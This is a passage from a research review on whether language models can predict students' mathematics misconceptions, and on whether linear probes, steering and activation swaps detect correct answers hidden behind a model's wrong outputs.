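Language models seem to need the right answer to write good wrong ones. In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, to write three distractors for each of 429 school mathematics questions. They measured what share of the experts' existing distractors, also three per question, the models reproduced.

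| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reply | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Prompt to think step by step | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning mode | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Reasoning also made DeepSeek much less likely to offer the correct answer as a distractor. When it replied immediately, its three distractors included an average of 0.39 correct answers per question, compared with 0.02 in reasoning mode.

The researchers then examined how the models came up with their distractors, using another model to label the steps in 240 traces. DeepSeek worked out a full solution before proposing any distractors in 92.5% of its traces, and GLM did so in 97.8%. In about three quarters of these cases, the model then introduced a mistake into one step of that solution.

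One trace concerns the expression (6 + 9m)/3, which simplifies to 2 + 3m. The model considered a student who divides only the 6 by 3 and gets 2 + 9m, and another who adds 6 and 9m to get 15m, then divides by 3 to get 5m. Each distractor comes from the correct calculation with one step done wrong, so a model that cannot do the calculation cannot produce distractors this way.

Zengaffinen and colleagues ran two further tests that help locate the difficulty. When they described a particular error and asked DeepSeek to solve the problem as a student who makes it, 92% of the answers were consistent with the description, so DeepSeek could reproduce a mistake once given a description of it. When they instead supplied the correct answer and asked for distractors, the match with the experts rose from 0.52 to 0.56. They conclude that failing to find the right answer and choosing poorly from the candidates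 are among the main causes of poor distractors.

This is reasonable evidence that good distractors depend on knowing the answer, but the gain seems too large to come only from questions that DeepSeek could not solve. If those made up 10% of the questions and the supplied answer helped only on them, their average match would have to rise by 0.40 to raise the overall figure by 0.04. A rise that large seems unlikely. The answer may also have helped on questions that DeepSeek could solve, for instance by clarifying ambiguous ones.

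Zengaffinen and colleagues report the match only as an average over all 429 questions, so the study does not measure whether good distractors predict a correct answer from question to question. To test this, one would sort the questions by whether the model solved them and compare the quality of its distractors in the two groups. The figures of 92.5% and 97.8% describe the order in which the models worked, and a model can follow that order and still get the solution wrong.

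The match is also an imperfect measure of quality. One error description can lead to several wrong answers. When DeepSeek imitated a described error, its answer matched the experts' distractor for that error only 62% of the time. The experts' distractors are also informed guesses about what students will choose.

### Predicting the most popular error

In *Foundational ASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) compared models' predictions with students' actual choices, using data from an American online platform for school mathematics. For each of 236 multiple-choice questions, they showed four models the question, the options and the correct answer, and asked which distractor students chose most often and which least often.

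| | Most popular distractor | Least popular distractor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35.5% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, ordinary version | 47.9% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, reasoning version | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Guessing | 35.8% | 35.8% |

With 236 questions, a model that guessed would usually score within about six percentage points of 35.8%. Only Llama and the ordinary version of Qwen clearly beat guessing on the most popular distractor. No model clearly beat guessing on the least popular one, and Llama and the reasoning version of Qwen did clearly worse.

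Reasoning models usually solve more mathematics problems than ordinary ones, yet the reasoning version of Qwen was worse than the ordinary version at both predictions. Worden and colleagues suggest that it overthinks a task that suits quick pattern matching. The prompt supplied the correct answer, so the result does not depend on whether the model could solve the problem. Having the right answer is not enough to predict the popular wrong one, as was also the case for the teachers who knew only the right answer.

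Some features of the test may make the models look worse than they are. A question needed only ten responses and one wrong answer to be included, so for some questions a handful of students may have determined which distractor counted as the most popular. Even a perfect judge of students would get some of these questions wrong. The researchers also counted a reply as wrong if their software could not extract an answer from it, which can push a score below chance.

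Predicting a particular student's errors was harder still. In another test, the models read at least 50 of a student's earlier answers, then predicted the student's exact answer to a new question. When the student's answer was wrong, the models predicted it 3.7% to 13.5% of the time. Llama predicted success on 85% of the questions that students got right, but predicted failure on only 13% of those they got wrong.

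Other researchers have models answer as students and count which wrong answers are most common. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports that simulated answers to reading questions, from 168 combinations of model and prompt, identified the students' most common wrong answer on 53.9% of questions, compared with 34.9% for guessing. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten open models imitate pupils at four levels of ability on 631 questions from a national mathematics assessment in the United States. The simulated classes reproduced the relative difficulty of the questions fairly well, with correlations of up to 0.82 when the researchers combined the best models. But their most common wrong answer matched that of real students on only about 31% to 47% of questions, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing.

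Acquaye and colleagues also found that models weaker at mathematics tended to imitate students' success rates better. If this held generally, stronger models would be worse at anticipating students, the reverse of what the teacher studies might suggest. But the pattern may depend more on model family than on mathematical ability. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B solved similar shares of the questions (81% and 83%), but the correlations with real success rates were about 0.43 for Llama and above 0.70 for Gemma. A comparison between models also would not show which of a single model's answers to trust.

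### When models make the students' mistakes

The teachers who answered wrongly mostly shared their students' misconceptions, and language models show the same tendency more weakly. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested Qwen and Llama models on 3,202 four-option questions in subjects from physics to the humanities. At least 50 students had answered each question. When a model chose a wrong option, the researchers checked how popular that option was among students.

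| | Wrong answers | Share on students' most popular distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1,781 | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 794 | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 435 | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,887 | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 747 | 54.2% |

If errors were random, a third of them would fall on the most popular distractor. The larger models made far fewer errors, but a somewhat higher share of those were errors that many students also make. This fits the idea that the mistakes stronger models still make are more often attractive misconceptions and less often arbitrary slips, although the models also failed on different sets of questions.

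For these figures, Liu and colleagues showed all four options in the prompt and took the most probable letter as the answer. They also scored the text of each option separately, given only the question. The share on the most popular distractor then dropped to 39–44%, so the overlap depends heavily on the format.

The researchers also compared the probabilities that models gave to the distractors with how often students chose them. For models with 7 billion parameters or more, the correlations were 0.28 to 0.37 for the distractors' letters and 0.13 to 0.18 for their text. These correlations measure how models weigh the distractors, and a model may give a popular distractor more weight than the others without being able to identify it as one that students will choose.

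The shared errors create the same problem for models as for teachers. Suppose a researcher asks Qwen2.5 72B to name the most popular wrong answer, and the model never names the option it has chosen as correct. It cannot succeed on the 59.3% of its errors that match the students' most popular one. If it guesses among the other three options on the remaining errors, it succeeds on about 14% of all the questions it got wrong. Guessing succeeds on 33% of the questions it got right. Success at naming the popular error would then predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.60, even without any information about students. Any study that uses this kind of question therefore has to beat 0.60 rather than 0.5.

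### Training models on misconceptions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, tested whether three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters could learn common errors without starting to make them. If a model could do this, its knowledge of errors would be compatible with giving right answers. The researchers first trained each model to solve at least 90% of a set of linear equations, then trained it on worked solutions that contained a known student error, such as expanding 3(2x + 5) to 6x + 5.

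As models trained on a single misconception learned to reproduce the error, they also began to fail on types of equation where it did not apply. Adding correct solutions to the training data, as few as one for every four faulty ones, largely fixed this for most misconceptions. Training on ten misconceptions at once did not cause this problem. With 100 to 800 examples of each, the models became steadily better at reproducing the errors, while their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from about 93% to 98%.

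The researchers suggest that seeing many different errors helps a model tell faulty from correct reasoning, but they did not test this directly. The contrast resembles that between a pupil who holds one misconception and a teacher who has seen many. Knowledge of errors has no fixed relation to correctness, because the relation depended on what else the model learned.

The training data had to show where each error occurred. When it contained only the wrong final answers, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, regardless of the amount of data. This result, like the traces that start from a correct solution and alter one step, suggests that models handle errors best as changes to a procedure. It may not apply to facts such as the capital of Australia, which involve no procedure. The experiment also compares average accuracy before and after training, so it does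 not show whether a model is more likely to answer a particular question correctly when it knows the popular wrong answers to that question.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies cross-tabulates whether a language model answers correctly against whether it predicts the popular error, as the teacher studies do for people. Worden and colleagues gave the models the right answer, so they could not measure whether the models would have answered correctly on their own. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk recorded the models' own answers but did not ask them to predict the students' answers.

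Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, come closest. They asked more than 20 models to estimate how hard students found questions from medical, language and college-admission exams, and separately had the models answer the questions. A model's difficulty estimates predicted which questions it would get wrong at close to chance level (AUROCs near 0.5). The estimates were also only loosely related to the difficulty students experienced. The rank correlation averaged 0.28, and the highest was 0.44, for GPT-4.1.

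This counts against the idea that a model's sense of what students find hard shows the limits of its own knowledge. But the models saw the correct answer while they estimated difficulty, and a question may look easy when the answer is shown. A question's difficulty is also distinct from which of its distractors is popular, as the simulated classes of Acquaye and colleagues showed.

A better test could use the question that Prelec and colleagues asked their respondents. A model would answer each question and, in a separate conversation without the answer key, predict what percentage of students choose each option, including the one it believes is right. A model that thinks the candle wax drips down could then predict that 59% of students agree, so it would no longer fail merely because it shares the popular belief.

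This version is also more practical because a user could score the predicted percentages without an answer key, using only a count of how people voted. Checking whether someone has named the most popular wrong answer requires knowing which answers are wrong. The theory of surprisingly popular answers implies that the predictions should be closer to the real vote on questions the model answers correctly. Researchers would have to compare questions of similar difficulty, since pooling easy and hard ones can reverse the result.

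Most of the data for such a test already exist, because Worden et al. and Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk both have records of which options students chose. Getting enough wrong answers from the model is harder. Qwen2.5 72B missed 435 of 3,202 questions, and stronger models will miss fewer. The signal would also be available only for questions that many people have already answered, unless a model's awareness of the popular error can be read from its internal activations.

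## Probing hidden states for competing answers

Every signal so far depends on what a model writes or on its output probabilities. Before a language model produces a token, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called *activations* or *hidden states*. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. If a model encodes the right answer, these numbers may reveal it even when all ten samples give the same wrong answer. Researchers look for such information by training *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations.

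### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe for correctness, researchers run a model on answers they know to be right or wrong and record the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer. They then fit a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. Training changes only *w* and *b*, not the language model. The probe is *linear* because it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For example, if the activations are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.8 and −0.5, and the constant is −0.3, then the sum is 0.8, which the probe converts to a 69% probability that the answer is correct.

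A probe has thousands of weights but often only a few hundred training questions, so it can fit chance patterns in its training data. Researchers therefore test it on questions it wasn't trained on, keeping all answers to a question together in either the training set or the test set. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that breaking this rule inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model.

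A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could detect almost perfectly whether a user typed the Australia question in capital letters, even if the capitals made no difference to the answer. A correctness probe may also rely on something that only correlates with being right, such as an easy topic.

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. One method, *steering*, adds a chosen direction, such as the probe's weights, to the activations while the model writes. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing the direction for a 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model. None consistently changed how often the model succeeded, although probes could partly predict its success.

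A probe can help a user decide which answers to check, whether or not the model itself uses the information the probe detects. But the user needs access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give for commercial models, and enough questions with known answers to train the probe.

### Correct answers behind wrong ones

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested probes on four Mistral and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They found the strongest signal at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table shows AUROC for separating right from wrong answers that two of the models wrote. Every method except the one in the third row focuses on the answer tokens.

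| | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, mathematics | Llama, trivia | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe at the answer did best in every column, although its lead on Llama's trivia answers was small. It also had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples from the same set of questions. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one set and tested it on another, it rarely did better than the token scores, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts.

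A probe can detect an error even if the activations contain no information about the right answer. Orgad and colleagues therefore used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions on which the model had no preference for the right answer. Part of this gain comes from how they grouped the questions. If the right answer appears in three of 30 samples and the same wrong answer appears in most of the others, a majority vote always fails, while even a random choice succeeds 10% of the time.

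Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined and measured this *hidden knowledge* more carefully. For each question, they form every possible pair of a right and a wrong answer and compute

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose the candidates for Australia's capital are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. If the model's output probabilities rank Sydney first and Canberra second, Canberra outranks two of the three wrong answers, so *K* is 0.67. If a probe ranks Canberra first, *K* is 1. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its average *K* is clearly higher when researchers score answers from its activations than when they use any method based on its output probabilities. Because *K* compares answers to the same question, a probe cannot raise it merely by recognizing easy questions.

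The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, book authors, record labels and manufacturers. The output-based methods included P(True) and the probability of the whole answer. Averaged over three models, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based method, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

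On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate on 9% of the questions, although the model had never produced it. Repeated sampling would not help on these questions. DINCO would probably miss the right answer too, because it relies on the model to generate the competing answers. A model's activations may therefore contain enough information to identify the right answer even when the model can't generate it.

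The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions about the same four relations, while the output-based methods had no training. In the 9% of cases, the right answer was the only candidate that the model had not written, so unusual wording could have made it stand out.

A model can also fail to use information in its prompt. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on prompts that assigned the word "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with long filler text after each, and then asked for the first key's word. With 256 tokens of filler after each assignment, the model was right 20% of the time. The researchers then trained a probe on cases where the model had chosen a wrong word. From the final layer, the probe identified the right word out of about 50 candidates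 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

This figure comes from the easiest of four settings. It fell to 39% with 512 tokens of filler. In a harder task, where the prompt paired the same key with several words and asked for the first, the figure was 35% with the shorter filler and 12% with the longer. The correct word was always in the prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence about facts that a model has to recall from training.

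### Errors that sampling misses

Probes would be most useful for confident errors. Orgad and colleagues tested whether a probe could identify questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in at least half of its 30 samples. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67, versus 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave many different answers. But the probe had to separate these repeated errors from all other answer patterns, including other kinds of error, which may be harder than separating wrong answers from right ones.

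*The Confidence Manifold* reports much higher scores on TruthfulQA. The researchers gave 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, each question with a true or a false reference answer. They trained a probe to tell the true answers from the false ones. On questions outside the training set, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. The table compares the probe with two other signals for four of the models.

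| | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2, 355 million parameters | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The probe's advantage did not extend to ordinary questions. On science, commonsense and fact-checking questions, Qwen2 7B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for a simple classifier based on its activations. The researchers conclude that activations are more informative than outputs only on questions where the model tends to confidently assert a misconception.

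Even on TruthfulQA, the comparison with semantic entropy is uneven because the probe scored answers that the researchers supplied. Semantic entropy is calculated only from the model's own samples, so it cannot tell a true supplied answer from a false one to the same question.

Users need to know whether the model's own answer is right, which appears to be much harder to detect than whether a supplied answer is right. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, the classifier for Qwen2 7B had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers but 0.688 on answers the model chose itself. A likely reason is that the wrong answers a model chooses are the ones that are hardest for it to distinguish from correct ones. The researchers also had the model write answers to 300 TruthfulQA questions, but did not report an AUROC because two automatic judges disagreed too often about which answers were correct.

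Surface cues in the reference answers may explain part of the high scores. The smallest GPT-2 model probably lacks accurate information about many misconceptions, yet its probe had an AUROC of 0.80, not far above the 0.715 that Namjoo and colleagues obtained from wording alone. The researchers ruled out length, which gave an AUROC of only 0.54. They also put phrases such as "The answer is:" before the answers, and the probe for Qwen2 7B still scored 0.926. But these phrases don't change the rest of the wording, so an answer phrased as a denial is still phrased as one. Llama-3.2-3B's probe had the highest AUROC, but its classifier was right only 27% of the time when Namjoo and colleagues reversed the usual wording.

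A probe trained on TruthfulQA also worked poorly on other question sets. On the science, commonsense and fact-checking questions, its average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several question sets and testing on a different one raised the average AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger models, but left the three GPT-2 models between 0.50 and 0.56. Only the larger models were instruction-tuned, so it is unclear whether size or tuning explains the difference.

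The researchers also tested whether the direction found by the probe affects what a model writes. On 617 TruthfulQA questions, Qwen2 7B had an error rate of 56% without steering, 61% when steered strongly away from correctness, and 52% when steered strongly towards it. In five other models, the difference between the two extremes was 3 to 10 percentage points. Steering along random directions had little effect in most models. This is evidence that the probe's direction influences the output. However, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the true reference answers than with the false ones, so steering could have lowered the measured error rate merely by making the model write more denials.

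An *erasure* test removed the correctness direction from the activations of five models, and the AUROC of a new classifier fell to about 0.5. The classifier therefore needed that direction, but the test doesn't show that the models need it to answer, because they didn't generate any text. A second method removed one direction after another, and after 32 removals a probe still had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 on the three larger models. Information about correctness may therefore be spread across more directions than the first method suggests.

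Kirin tested whether a probe could identify a model's correct answers better than surface features could. The model answered each logic question four times, and the probe chose one of the four answers. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, the probe chose a right answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only surface features, such as length and whether the answer had a final line, chose a right answer 35 times. Many of the wrong answers had run out of space, which the selector could detect without any information about the logic. On 32 other questions, where all the answers were complete, the probe was right 27 times and the selector 24, too small a difference to establish that the probe was better.

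Kirin also tests whether a probe adds information beyond agreement among samples. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Among logic answers that matched every other usable sample for the question, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69. Self-consistency cannot rank these answers because they all have full agreement, so this is direct evidence that activations can flag some confident errors. The evidence is limited, though, because only 36 of the 1,855 answers were wrong and each question had at most four samples. Adding the probe to a baseline that combined agreement with length, token confidence and features of the question did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to accept.

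The visible text contained much of the same information. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe gave the right one a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did so in 75%.

### Whether the activations contain the misconception

These probes test for truth or for signs of an error. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, looked for the tempting mistakes themselves. They used Eedi, a collection of school mathematics questions in which most wrong options are labelled with the misconception behind them. In one question, students must solve 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7, and the correct answer is 10 ≤ n. The wrong option 2 ≤ n is labelled as using the same operation instead of the inverse when solving an equation.

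Only 23 misconceptions had at least 15 examples, which left 565 distractors. The researchers trained probes on six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to identify the misconception behind a distractor after the model had read the question and that distractor. The probes were right 41% to 47% of the time, compared with 9.6% for always naming the most common misconception. They were right almost as often, 40% to 45% of the time, when the model had read the question without any of the options.

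Kavuri and colleagues consider this consistent with models encoding likely errors as they read a question. A simpler explanation is that the probes partly recognize the topic. At least four of the 23 misconceptions concern rounding. Together they account for 109 distractors, 43 of which involve rounding down instead of up. A probe that recognized only the topic and always guessed this misconception would be right for 39% of the 109. Where a topic has just one labelled misconception, recognizing the topic would be enough to identify the misconception.

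The prompt also stated the topic in a line before the question. The researchers tested the probes on topics that were not in the training data, but with 757 narrowly defined topics, a new one can closely resemble one from training. Their second experiment shows that probes can easily detect this kind of information. On word problems from another collection, the probes identified which of 25 concepts, such as simple interest or probability, a question required, with 82% to 84% accuracy when the prompt included an option and 85% to 87% when it did not.

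Of the 391 Eedi questions, 53 have distractors that come from different misconceptions, and these questions could help separate the two explanations. The distractors within each question share a topic, so a probe that could match each one to its misconception would have to detect more than the topic.

The probes could identify misconceptions at earlier layers than they could identify correct options. Across the six models, the misconception probe reached 80% of its best improvement over chance between 28% and 53% of the way through the layers, compared with 57% to 96% for a probe that judged whether an option was correct. The topic explanation would also predict this order, because recognizing a rounding question is easier than solving it. The correctness probe was weak, with an accuracy of 74% to 79%, compared with 75% for calling every option wrong.

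As a control, Kavuri and colleagues trained a probe to predict the letter of the correct option from the question alone. It was right 26% to 29% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that the activations do not simply contain the answer key. But this result does little to show whether the model knows the answer, because a model that had already worked out 10 ≤ n could not know that this would be option B before it saw the options. A better control would have the model solve the question without options and record whether it succeeds. The results could also be used to test whether models are right more often on questions where a probe can identify the misconception.

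### Supporting one answer or eliminating the others

Asking a model to eliminate wrong options makes it consider distractors explicitly, and earlier experiments found that it then often reaches a different answer. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) examined how such a prompt changes the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B on multiple-choice questions from 17 MMLU subjects and a Chinese medical exam. The researchers used one prompt that asked for the correct option and another that asked for the incorrect ones. They ended both with the same added token, which had no learned meaning, so that they could compare activations at the same position.

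The activations at this token were similar for the two prompts in the early layers, but clearly different in the middle layers. Gao and colleagues then swapped the activations, so that the model answered the support prompt with those from the elimination prompt, and vice versa. In the table, overlap is the number of questions the model answered correctly with both prompts, as a percentage of those it answered correctly with at least one. Each cell shows this percentage before and after the swap.

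| | Accuracy, support prompt | Accuracy, elimination prompt | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 | 75.5 → 76.6 |
| Qwen, medical exam | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 | 78.1 → 81.6 |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 73.0 → 78.2 |
| GLM, medical exam | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 | 78.7 → 82.5 |

Before the swap, Qwen was about equally accurate on MMLU with either prompt, but it didn't get all the same questions right. The figures imply that it answered about 56% of the questions correctly with both prompts and another 18% with only one or the other. For those 18%, the model could reach the right answer, but whether it did depended on the prompt.

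The swap shows that the activations affect the answers, which a probe alone cannot show. Their content also matters, because replacing them with zeros or random values changed the responses much more than swapping them did. However, accuracy improved whichever prompt supplied the activations, so one prompt's activations were not simply better than the other's. The higher accuracy also explains some of the increase in overlap, since two sets of correctly answered questions usually share more questions as both grow.

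The activations may differ because the two prompts set different tasks, even if neither leads the model to represent particular wrong answers. A probe trained to identify which distractor the model is eliminating would come closer to testing whether it represents them. Gao and colleagues also do not test whether an answer is more likely to be right when the two prompts agree on it.
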